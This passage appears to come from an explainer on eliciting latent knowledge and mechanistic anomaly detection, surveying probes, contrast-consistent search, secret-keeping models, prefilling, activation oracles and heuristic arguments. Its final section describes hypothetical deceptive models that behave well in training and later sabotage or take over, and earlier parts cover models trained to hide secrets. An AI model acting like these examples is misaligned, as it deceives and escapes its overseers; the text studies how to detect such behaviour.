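The author also suggests following each variable from its first appearance in training, because a word's history can help fix its meaning. "Neptune" refers to a planet partly because people gave it that name in 1846 and others passed it on. Researchers might be able to interpret a simple early version of the predictor completely, then track its variables as it grows. They could lose track if the predictor suddenly changed its whole way of representing the world.

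*ELK Thought Dump* approaches the question through the *radical interpreter*, a hypothetical being from philosophy who knows every fact that determines the meaning of a language but doesn't yet understand the language. If the meaning of "diamond" depends partly on where the diamonds are, the radical interpreter knows where they are, but the people who train a reporter don't when the cameras are wrong.

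How much of this matters depends on what counts as an honest answer. Friedl and colleagues define it as the answer the agent considers most probable given what it observes. They prove that in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable and informed agent is honest exactly when its answers are true. But these results assume shared variables, so they don't address the objection from logic, which is about how a reporter could learn what a question refers to.

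### Concepts that people don't have yet

Even a correct translation can leave out something important. Suppose the vault contains a piece of jade in 1763, a century before people discovered that "jade" refers to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The predictor knows the difference and forecasts that a plan will turn the jadeite into nephrite. If someone asks whether the jade will still be in the vault, an honest reporter answers yes. If people need jadeite in particular, this answer omits a serious loss, and nobody in 1763 would know to ask which mineral will be there.

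A reporter could try to warn people about such cases by checking whether its answer changes under many possible refinements of the human concept. For example, the answer is no if "jade" comes to mean only jadeite, but yes if it continues to cover both minerals. The same check might catch the mirrored dog, since a refined concept of health could include being able to live on ordinary food. But people could refine any concept in countless ways, so the reporter would need a way to select the relevant refinements, or it would warn about mirrored diamonds too. The warnings would also become more frequent as predictors became more advanced, which is when people would most need clear answers.

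It could be worse if the reporter adopted the refined concepts without telling anyone. Imagine that people don't distinguish moonshine from water and keep a bottle of moonshine in the vault. A robber swaps it for a bottle of H₂O. Someone asks whether the bottle of water is still there, and the reporter, using "water" as a chemist would, answers yes.

A critic of current research thinks new concepts are a more general problem. In this critic's view, researchers who study ontology identification empirically search where it is easiest, for things they already recognize, and will get stuck when a system starts to think in ways that are new to humanity. The critic distinguishes adding an idea to an existing way of thinking from reorganizing that way of thinking. A programmer does the first by writing one more function, and the second by rewriting a program in a different style that reveals its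 underlying structure. A dictionary of a model's variables would need only a new entry after an added idea, but might be useless after a reorganization.

One reply is that the field is small, so the hard questions may just be ones that nobody has tried yet. A participant in the same discussion guessed that only 100 to 1,000 people worked on interpretability full time. The critic described one possible experiment, without much enthusiasm. A system would learn to play gambling games and predict simple physical systems, and researchers would try to detect that it was starting to use Bayesian reasoning before it did so explicitly. This would be an easy version of the problem, because the researchers would already understand Bayesian reasoning.

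Researchers have already found some unfamiliar concepts, such as the AlphaZero concepts that the four grandmasters studied, so the claim that empirical work finds only familiar ones is too strong. But those concepts were still about a familiar chessboard, and they are not evidence that anyone could follow a system through a complete change of ontology. ELK may not always require this, because a reporter can leave a new concept unexplained if it doesn't affect whether the diamond is still there.

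## Experiments on reading what a model knows

Researchers have tested simple reporters on language models, which predict text rather than camera footage. A language model's output doesn't always match the information in its activations. For example, the model may repeat a popular misconception because people often do, even if its activations distinguish it from the truth. Researchers try to recover this information from the activations and compare it with answers they already know.

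### Linear probes

The simplest reporter is a *linear probe*. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p(x) = σ(w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + b)

Here aᵢ(x) are the activations for the input x, training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant b, and σ maps any sum to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it. A linear probe can do very little computation itself, so if it works, the network has already done most of the computation.

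Suppose one activation in the vault's predictor is high when the diamond is present, and another is high when the footage shows a diamond. The two rise and fall together in the easy cases that people can label, so a probe fits the labels equally well with all its weight on either one. A probe that uses only the first activation is a direct translator, but sensor tampering fools a probe that uses only the second.

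The labels don't determine which of these probes training will find, so researchers have to find out by experiment. They train the probe on easy cases and test it on hard ones whose answers they have held back. If it gets the hard cases right, the truth must be readable along a single direction, and training must have found that direction rather than another that fits the easy labels. This is evidence only about that network and that kind of hard case. Researchers also have to know the hard answers themselves, so they can't run the test in the situations where they would most need a reporter.

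### Truth as a consistent direction

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find the truth without labels. They reasoned that truth is logically consistent and that few other features of a network are. For example, if a statement has a 90% chance of being true, its negation should have a 10% chance.

Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for the "No" statements, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then trains a linear probe to minimize

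loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the two statements. The first term penalizes inconsistency, and the second penalizes hedging. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 are perfectly consistent but give 0.25. The loss doesn't specify which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the more accurate one.

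Nobody had deliberately hidden anything in these models. The questions were ordinary ones, such as whether a film review was positive, and the baseline was the model's own answer. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for their bias toward particular answers, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. (The averages leave out a sixth model because it had already trained on most of the datasets.)

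Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions answered incorrectly. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS, which read the same model's activations, scored 83.8%, so the model still seemed to have the right answers internally. But the researchers noticed that a prompt starting with correct answers had a similar effect, so the misleading prompt may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual.

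Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. Let h(q) be 1 if a question q has some yes-or-no property, such as an even number of words, and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe sets p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q), the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is exactly zero whatever the property is.

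This proves that such probes exist, but a linear probe might not be able to express them and training might not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and in many runs CCS identified the added word perfectly. They then replaced these words with the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They caution that these probes might only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

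In a subtler test, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and giving wrong answers only for texts about companies, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt left out her answer for the final text. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values. When the final text was about a company, almost half of them predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given, and they were mostly right about other topics. Two standard statistical methods that don't use consistency were less affected, although they had failed the earlier tests.

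The consistency requirement may add little accuracy even when CCS works. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, using the direction along which the paired activations differed most was 70.1% accurate, almost as good as CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the statements, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either.

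A probe that reports Alice's opinion is close to a human simulator. Representing what different people believe helps a model predict the text they write, and one person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Burns had suggested that a model would have few enough truth-like features to check individually. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, including the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Researchers could discard any candidate that gets easy questions wrong, but this would still leave the simulated beliefs of a careful, well-informed person, which are the ones that matter for ELK.

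### Quirky models

Probes trained on labels did well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. For ELK, though, they must also work where the model's output is wrong. Mallen and Belrose (2023) built a test for this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a narrower set of examples) to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. For example, if Bob's rule for addition adds an extra 10 and the question is whether 23 + 34 = 67, the model answers "no" for Alice and "yes" for Bob.

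The hidden fact is the correct answer to Bob's questions. Mallen and Belrose trained probes on Alice's questions, where the correct answer always matches the model's upcoming output. A probe can fit those labels by reading either the truth or the upcoming output, but only one that reads the truth will be right about Bob's questions. In a harder version, the probe is trained on easy questions and tested on more difficult ones.

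They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The baseline was the model's own output, which is accurate for Alice and misleading for Bob. The result is the share of that gap that the probe closes:

share recovered = (probe for Bob − output for Bob) / (output for Alice − output for Bob)

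The best method, a linear probe trained with labels on pairs of contrasting statements, recovered 89% of the gap between the output's scores for Alice and Bob across the 12 datasets. For example, if the output scored 0.95 for Alice and 0.30 for Bob, a probe that recovered this share would score about 0.88 for Bob. On questions harder than the ones it had trained on, the probe recovered 75%. Probes usually worked best in the middle layers, probably because the last layers mostly represent what the model is about to output.

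This is some of the best evidence that training on easy cases can produce something like a direct translator. But the test is easier than the vault because Bob's answers are often wrong on Alice's questions, so the labels rule out a probe that always gives Bob's answer. In the vault, a human observer's beliefs match every label, so the labels can't rule out a human simulator. Fine-tuning also trained the models to give the correct answers for Alice, which encouraged clear internal representations of those answers. Later researchers reused the quirky models to test anomaly detection.

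### Models trained to keep secrets

Unlike the quirky models, the models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) were trained to hide what they knew. They were trained to use a fact while denying that they knew it. Some gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. Others gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender, but denied knowing the user's gender. A third kind followed instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols, but never revealed them.

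The researchers scored each tool by how much it helped a smaller language model, the *auditor*, guess the secret. The auditor was told what kind of secret to look for and saw one prompt with the model's response. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the coded instruction. One tool, the *logit lens*, applies the network's final step to the activations of a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring words. Another lists the most informative latents from a sparse autoencoder.

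On ordinary prompts, these tools usually did better than the baseline, in which the auditor saw only the prompt and response. They gave little or no help when applied to the model before fine-tuning, so the improvement probably came from the secret itself.

When the researchers prompted the model for the secret directly, however, a simple method called *prefilling* worked much better. They wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model finish the sentence. Prefilling and a similar method, in which the model wrote the user's next message, succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and the coded instruction. No method worked well for the secret word. A model can refuse to reveal a word without computing anything about it, so in many cases the activations may not have contained the word.

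The way researchers train a secret into a model can also make it too easy to find. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), by the same group, reported that both prompting and interpretability tools could recover a secret word. In a draft of the later study, the tools also looked very effective at recovering the secret word. The researchers then realized that training on so few subjects had biased the model's activations toward the secret. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

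Prefilling works because a language model that has started the right sentence can complete it with the secret. The vault's predictor outputs only video, so this method can't be used on it. Prefilling is useful for auditing chatbots, but its success also suggests that these secrets are easier to elicit than the knowledge ELK is about.

### Decoders that answer in English

A probe answers only the question it was trained on. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed a reporter that accepts any question in English. An *activation oracle* is a copy of a language model with extra training in reading activations. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, researchers take an activation vector v from the model under study, scale it to the length of the oracle's own vector h, and add the two:

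h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle trained on about a million examples of three kinds of task: answering questions about instructions a model had received, classifying texts (for instance, by whether a statement was true), and predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. None of the activations came from a fine-tuned model.

The researchers then tested the oracle on the same three kinds of secret that Cywiński and colleagues had used, and scored whether it answered a single direct question correctly. It found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool, and the coded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It also matched or beat the best prompting method on two of the three secrets. In a fourth test, the researchers had trained models to give bad advice, and an auditor had to use the difference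 between the old and new activations to work out what had changed. The oracle and the best existing tool both scored about 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the advice, such as risky investments.

The oracle's improvement over earlier tools is impressive, but it still gets the secret word wrong four times out of five, so it isn't reliable enough to guard a vault. Karvonen and colleagues also found that it often answers even when its confidence is low, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty.

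An oracle might also get answers right for the wrong reason. Activations retain much of the text that produced them, so the oracle could reconstruct that text and answer from it, ignoring anything else the model had worked out. Researchers call this *text inversion*. An oracle that relied on it would be much like a human simulator.

Karvonen and colleagues tested for text inversion by fine-tuning models on biographies of 100 invented people. They then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favorite food. The oracle came from a version of the model that had never seen the biographies, so it couldn't find the answer in the text or in its own memory. The oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

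These oracles must therefore be using information besides the text. But the fine-tuned open models could answer more than 80% of such questions themselves, so their oracles recovered only a small part of what the models had learned. The activations may not have contained much more, since linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate. It proposes improvements, including reading several layers and word positions at once. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares oracles that differ only in whether their training activations came from an ordinary model or from one that keeps a secret word. It describes blind spots for particular concepts, which would be a serious problem if sensor tampering were one of them.

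Some questions have answers that are harder to check than a secret word. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to judge whether a model believes it is in a test or in real use. The oracle gets the question with the two options in both orders, because it may favor whichever comes last. *Split Personality Training* (2026) replaces the separate decoder with a second persona inside the model, which has direct access to the model's internal state. This might make the model's knowledge easier to elicit, but the persona could still learn to give the answers its trainers expect.

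### Words a model is ready to use

A different approach is to look for the part of a model's activations that it could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the *Jacobian lens* for this purpose. For each word, the lens finds the direction in a layer's activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. It uses the matrix

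J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the activation vector at one layer and word position, and h_final is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. J gives the average effect of a small change in h on the end of the computation, over many positions in a thousand prompts. Multiplying h by J and applying the network's final step gives a ranked list of words. The logit lens is the same calculation without J.

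The researchers tested the lens on things the model had computed but not written down, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Over many similar trials, the target word reached the top of the lens's list in a substantial share of cases, but almost never when the prompt didn't tell the model to think about the target.

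They also checked that changing these representations changed the model's answers. When the model had to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer". After they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

For a more systematic test, they split each of the vectors that represent various concepts into a part that the lens could express with a few word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of a vector's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

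The logit lens is the simple baseline, and the Jacobian lens improves on it mainly in the earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues say the logit lens captures much of the same structure, but less reliably. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the Jacobian lens, reproduces a small example on an open model.

Some of the most interesting results for translation are cases where the lens shows nothing. In one test, researchers gave the model a passage that had to continue with an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three places in the same passage. A model can therefore use a distinction without having a word for it ready. Similarly, the vault's predictor might use the difference between a diamond and a screen to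 forecast a rip, without representing that difference in a form a lens could put into words.

The expressible part never made up more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Most of the variance in the vectors for ordinary concepts was also in the remainder, so the remainder's size doesn't show that it consists of alien concepts. But it could still include many computations that no list of words describes. The basic lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it couldn't name a concept for which people have no word.

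### Testing an unfamiliar ontology

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers were looking from the start for a human concept, such as a positive review, a correct sum, a user's gender or the word "gold". The models had learned from human writing, so they were likely to represent such concepts. Successful probes and decoders therefore show that researchers can retrieve concepts they share with a model, but are only weak evidence that anyone could translate concepts that people don't have.

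Retrieval is still part of ELK, because Friedl and colleagues' theorems show that training can produce a dishonest reporter even when people and the model use the same variables. Experiments on the quirky models partly test whether it does, but a larger gap between ontologies could change the result. If "diamond" has a long definition in the predictor's variables, a linear probe may be unable to express it and could instead learn a simpler feature, such as whether the footage shows a diamond. An activation oracle could express a longer definition, but if people can label only the easy cases, it could still learn to simulate the labelers.

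The AlphaZero concepts that grandmasters studied are closer to an unfamiliar ontology, but that experiment didn't test whether a reporter could use them to answer questions about hidden facts.

A more direct test would use a model whose ontology differs from the human one in a way that researchers understand. For example, they could train a network to predict the Game of Life cell by cell, then label some cases using only the number of live cells in each large block, as Christiano and colleagues' imaginary observers would. Because the researchers could see the whole grid, they would know where every glider was. They could then check whether a reporter trained on those labels reports gliders that the block counts don't reveal, or only predicts what the observers would believe.

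## Detecting that a behaviour has an unusual cause

Researchers use probes and activation oracles to find out what a model represents as true. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) has the narrower aim of telling whether a model produced a familiar output in the usual way. Mark Xu, who helped develop the idea, compared it to quality control in a factory in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. The managers may have no definition of a bad widget, but they know the average widget is good. They measure every widget and hold back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Measuring the outside world doesn't help if an AI system can tamper with all the sensors, so MAD applies the same kind of test to the computation inside the model.

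### The formal problem

The Alignment Research Center's 2022 post on mechanistic anomaly detection starts with a function f that runs the model on an input and returns a number measuring some property of the output. In the vault example, the input x is a plan, the predictor forecasts the camera footage, and f scores how much that footage looks like an undisturbed diamond. The method also needs a trusted dataset D, here a set of plans that people are sure involve no tampering. Scores on D vary around their average, E[f], because under some plans a robber visibly takes the diamond.

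For a new plan x\*, the deviation to explain is f(x\*) − E[f]. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1, the average is 0.7 and the new plan scores 1. If the mechanisms behind the variation on D account for the whole deviation of 0.3, the diamond appears on camera for the usual reasons. If they account for only 0.05, something else produced the other 0.25. MAD therefore requires an explanation π of the behavior on D and a way to measure how much of the new deviation π accounts for.

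*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) studies a version of the same problem. A defender receives a trained network without knowing how it was trained, along with a trusted set of examples on which it behaves normally. For each new input, the defender must decide whether the output comes from mechanisms that were at work on the trusted set. The method compares inputs using *influence functions*, which estimate how much the network's results on two inputs depend on the same weights.

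An unusual mechanism is different from an unusual input. In Xu's example, a model that has learned to add uses the same algorithm on larger numbers than it has ever received, so the input is unusual but the mechanism isn't. The mechanism can also be unusual when the input isn't. Suppose a language model writes stories in which characters get factual questions wrong. In most of them the model lacks the correct answer, but in one it has the answer and predicts that the character would lie. The text of that story might look just like the others.

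Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives two reasons why looking for unusual activations may not be enough to detect unusual mechanisms. First, simple methods treat every direction in activation space as equally important, but some directions affect the model's behaviour much more than others. In the vault's predictor, for example, an activation that tracks the weather might vary widely without affecting the diamond, while a small change in one that tracks a screen matters a lot. Second, the anomaly may depend on a combination of activations, such as the product of three of them, even when each one is within its normal range. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found no detector that worked across all their models and tasks, which gives some support to Neyman's caution.

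Neyman's alternative is to find the features that explain why the model does well on D, then use only those features to predict its score on x\*, because running the whole model would give the score regardless of its cause. If the features predict a high score, the model is doing well on x\* for the same reasons as on D. If they predict a low score but the model gets a high one, the detector flags x\*.

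### The swap between two frames

A picture of a diamond is a very specific pattern of millions of pixels. In the predictor's forecasts, the pattern also persists over time, and views from different camera angles are consistent. This can't be a coincidence. One explanation is that training made the predictor match reality, where diamonds stay in place. But after training, the outputs depend only on the weights and the inputs, so there should also be an explanation in those terms. The Alignment Research Center calls this the mechanistic explanation, and it is the one that MAD needs.

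The explanation depends on the predictor. A simple predictor might treat objects as basic things that last. A more detailed one might simulate physics, and then the explanation has several steps. The diamond's atoms keep roughly the same arrangement, so they reflect light the same way from one frame to the next, and the image doesn't change.

When a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the first step fails. The image now stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light the same way. If the robber tampers with the camera instead, a different step fails, because the camera no longer records light from the diamond.

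Even a replica that matched the diamond atom for atom would be an anomaly. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances aren't strong enough to move them. The swap is an enormous disturbance, and the atoms end up in the same arrangement only because somebody planned it. Few owners would mind such a swap, so this case shows that the method responds to unusual causes whether or not the owner loses anything. The post suggests that if a robber does something that leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could simply define that as not stealing it.

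To check whether a step has failed, people need a precise idea of what an explanation is, and the post says its authors didn't yet have an adequate one.

### Heuristic arguments

A mathematical proof would be the most reliable explanation, but nobody expects to prove that a large network will keep predicting a stable diamond. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose something weaker. When people want to estimate the average of a product XY and know nothing about how X and Y are related, they can start by assuming that the two are independent:

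E[XY] ≈ E[X] E[Y]

A *heuristic argument* relies on the *presumption of independence*, which means estimating a quantity by assuming that the things it depends on are independent, then revising the estimate if there is a reason to.

Mathematicians already argue this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if the primality of x and x + 2 were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. They aren't quite independent, because if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Including this one, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30% overall. For x and x + 1, the independence assumption fails completely, since one of the two is always even. The twin prime estimate is easy to make, but it is always open to revision if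 someone finds another relationship between x and x + 2. A proof would have to rule out every such relationship.

A *heuristic estimator* is a program that does this automatically. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments, each of which points out something that the default assumption missed, and returns a best guess. A small calculation shows how it works. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent random inputs, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose a network computes

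f = (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂)

The first factor has an average of 0 and the second has an average of 1. If the estimator treats them as independent, its guess for the average of f is 0 × 1 = 0. But z₂ appears in both factors, so they tend to rise and fall together. Their covariance measures this tendency:

Cov(z₁ + z₂, 1 + z₂) = Cov(z₂, z₂) = 1

The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the new estimate is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct. The argument that corrected the guess is a short list of pairs of values whose covariance the estimator should track. It also explains the result, since f is positive on average only because z₂ appears in both factors.

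The estimator would make the same kind of calculation for a neural network, layer by layer. Xu expects the default guess to be fairly good when the weights are random, because nothing has made the neurons' values depend on each other in a consistent direction. Training creates such dependencies, and a heuristic argument lists the ones that matter.

Covariances between pairs can miss a relationship among three or more quantities. Suppose X and Y are independent fair coin flips with values 1 and −1, and Z is their product. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are 0, but XYZ is always 1. *Cumulants* extend covariance by measuring the part of a relationship among several quantities that doesn't show up in smaller groups of them. In *cumulant propagation*, the estimator tracks the cumulants listed in the argument and assumes the rest are zero.

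That assumption can lead to impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the covariance of X with Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y with Z. Nobody has calculated the covariance of X with Z, so the estimator sets it to 0. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2

but a square can't be negative. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which brings the estimate up to 0.42. Christiano and colleagues don't know an efficient way to make the corresponding repair for higher cumulants. They list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, including never giving a negative estimate for something that provably can't be negative, and they know of no estimator that has all six. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which continues this work under the name *deductive estimation*,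 reports that there has been little other research on formalizing it.

MAD needs the reason for a network's behaviour, and averaging the network's outputs over many inputs doesn't show which mechanism is at work on a new input. If a program returns 1 on a thousand random inputs, this is better evidence that it nearly always returns 1 than any heuristic argument would be. But someone could get the same evidence from a program whose code had been deliberately scrambled, without learning why it returns 1.

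The explanation also has to be fairly short. Checking every possible input would prove that a program always returns 1, but would leave that fact just as mysterious. Christiano and colleagues suggest scoring an explanation by how likely it makes the behavior, minus a penalty for length, though they don't think length is quite the right penalty.

True arguments can also mislead if somebody cherry-picks them. Suppose a sum has 1,000 terms, half of them +1 and half −1. An argument that lists 100 of the +1 terms moves the estimate from 0, which is correct, to 100. A search for explanations of a network's good behavior could make the same mistake if it collected only facts that favor good behavior.

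A computer can check a heuristic argument, so people don't have to understand it. This is the main difference from interpretability, and the reason mechanistic anomaly detection might work on a network whose concepts are unfamiliar. The argument can refer to the covariance of neurons 212 and 3,040 without anyone knowing what either represents.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test explanations with experiments instead of estimates. A hypothesis consists of a diagram of the network's computation, a simpler diagram of what the network is thought to be doing, and a list of which parts correspond. If the hypothesis is right, researchers should be able to replace many of the network's activations with activations from other inputs without changing its performance.

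Suppose a small network takes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D combines the results and answers yes if either is. The third number and another part, C, don't matter. The researchers run the network on (5, 6, 7). They should be able to replace A's activation with the one it has on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. They should also be able to replace C's activation with one from any input.

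The full procedure works backward from the output and makes every kind of replacement that the hypothesis allows, choosing the other inputs at random. The researchers repeat this many times and compare the average performance with the original network's. If performance drops, the network was using information that the hypothesis left out.

Other researchers often test whether part of a network matters by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Redwood Research objects that this can give the rest of the network values it never receives in normal use, so a change in performance may not show what the part does. Replacing the activation with one from another real input keeps it within its usual range of values but removes its connection to the current input.

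Redwood Research tried the method on a two-layer language model and on a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Redwood acknowledges that some wrong hypotheses can pass, because the test checks only whether a hypothesis sorts inputs into the right groups, such as "greater than 3" and "not greater than 3", and not how the network then uses that difference.

The Alignment Research Center regards causal scrubbing as another possible definition of explanation for MAD. For instance, a detector might find a set of connections in the vault's predictor that is enough to reproduce the forecasts on D when the values carried by all other connections are replaced with values from random inputs. It would then make the same replacements for a new plan. If the forecast no longer shows a diamond, the original forecast must have depended on some part of the network that made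 no difference on the trusted plans.

### Which reasons to trust

A messy network is unlikely to have one mechanism for predicting a stable diamond, and may instead use many rules of thumb. Tampering may be among the reasons for its prediction even if none of the trusted plans involves tampering, because the network may still assign it a small probability. A complete explanation of the prediction would then include tampering, so a detector that accepted every reason in the explanation would accept tampering.

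The Alignment Research Center proposes a cautious rule for this. In the simplest case there are N separate reasons why the diamond can appear safe, and they account for shares p₁, p₂, …, p_N of the cases on D. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but if people have prepared D carefully, they may be confident that the bad ones add up to no more than a small number ε. A set of reasons S is *plausibly good* if

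sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

Any such set could be the complete list of good reasons. For a new input, the detector checks how well each plausibly good set explains the behavior, and flags the plan unless all of them explain it well.

Suppose there are five reasons for the diamond to appear safe:

| Reason | Share on D | At ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes near the vault | 0.50 | Passes | Passes |
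| The doors keep a robber out | 0.30 | Passes | Passes |
| The alarm scares a robber away | 0.191 | Passes | Passes |
| An earthquake jams the doors shut | 0.008 | Flagged | Passes |
| Somebody tampers with the camera | 0.001 | Flagged | Flagged |

At ε = 0.01, a plausibly good set has to cover at least 0.99. Coverage is 0.992 without the earthquake, 0.999 without tampering, and 0.991 without both. All three sets meet the threshold, so the detector flags any plan that depends on the earthquake or tampering, even though the earthquake is harmless. A set without the alarm falls short, because the other four reasons cover only 0.809.

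At ε = 0.002, a set has to cover at least 0.998. The detector can still leave out tampering but not the earthquake, so it flags only tampering. If people were overconfident and chose ε = 0.0005, a set would have to cover 0.9995, the detector couldn't leave out anything, and tampering would pass. In this example, ε has to be at least 0.001 and less than 0.008. Choosing a value that is too high is safer than choosing one that is too low, because people would lose some good plans but not the diamond. If the harmless reason were rarer than tampering, no value would work, because any ε that let the detector leave out tampering would also let it leave out the harmless reason.

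False alarms also depend on how finely the explanation divides the reasons. If "nobody comes near the vault" were 100 separate mechanisms with a share of 0.005 each, then at ε = 0.01 the detector could leave any one of them out of the explanation, and it would flag ordinary plans. The Alignment Research Center gives an extreme case, with a billion equally common kinds of object permanence and ε set to one in a billion. It suggests making ε smaller or having the AI system produce a range of plans whose reasons are about as varied as those on D.

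Real explanations don't come as a list of separate reasons, so the general rule uses *sub-explanations*. A sub-explanation keeps some of the mechanisms in π and ignores others, and it is plausibly good if it still explains 1 − ε of the behavior on D. The detector again searches for the plausibly good one that explains the least of the behavior on x\*. In Xu's version, the sub-explanation has to explain 99.9% of the variance in the model's behavior during training. If one does this but fails to explain the behavior on the new input, that behavior depends on something responsible for at most 0.1% of the variance in training.

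The rule works only if there are limits on what a sub-explanation can leave out. Suppose a sub-explanation could keep every mechanism but ignore its effect on a single plan, x\*. It would explain D perfectly, since x\* isn't in D, but nothing about x\*. Every plan has a sub-explanation like this, so the detector would flag them all. According to the post, choosing a sub-explanation should be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can sort individual cases arbitrarily.

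The terms might be covariances, as in the calculation with z₁ and z₂. A sub-explanation there could drop covariances but couldn't make exceptions for particular inputs. Dropping the covariance between the two factors would lower the estimate from 1 to 0, so every plausibly good sub-explanation has to keep it. In a large network the terms may be much harder to separate. Xu doubts that anyone could look at a program and count seven distinct mechanisms in it, and he expects layers of mechanisms that split, merge and affect each other. Choosing terms also means choosing variables, so, as in the x² − y² example, two detectors with the same ε could flag different plans.

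### Models that behave well only in training

The Alignment Research Center hopes that MAD will also help with *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal. The post describes a hypothetical model that is trained to predict videos but chooses its outputs to maximise the number of paperclips made. In training, it works out that it must predict accurately to survive. After deployment, it gives deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion.

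The same parts of the network may produce both kinds of answer, so a detector that only checked which parts were active could miss the change. But in training, the answers vary between videos because the model's beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. After deployment, the answers vary with what would help the rebellion, which an explanation of the variation in training wouldn't cover.

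Filan raised a case in which the difference is harder to see. Every day the model makes the same plan, which is to behave well until day 50 and then take over. On day 3, for example, it checks the date and behaves well. If training stops at day 40, the model never misbehaves in training. On day 50 it makes the same plan and checks the date in the same way, so it isn't obvious that the mechanism has changed.

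Xu replied that an explanation of the model's good behavior has to mention the check. Someone reading through the computation would want to know why a model with such a plan had never harmed anyone, and the answer would be that the date was always before day 50 in training. That fact is part of π. It stops being true on day 50, so π no longer applies and the detector raises an alarm, even if no one has worked out what the model is about to do.

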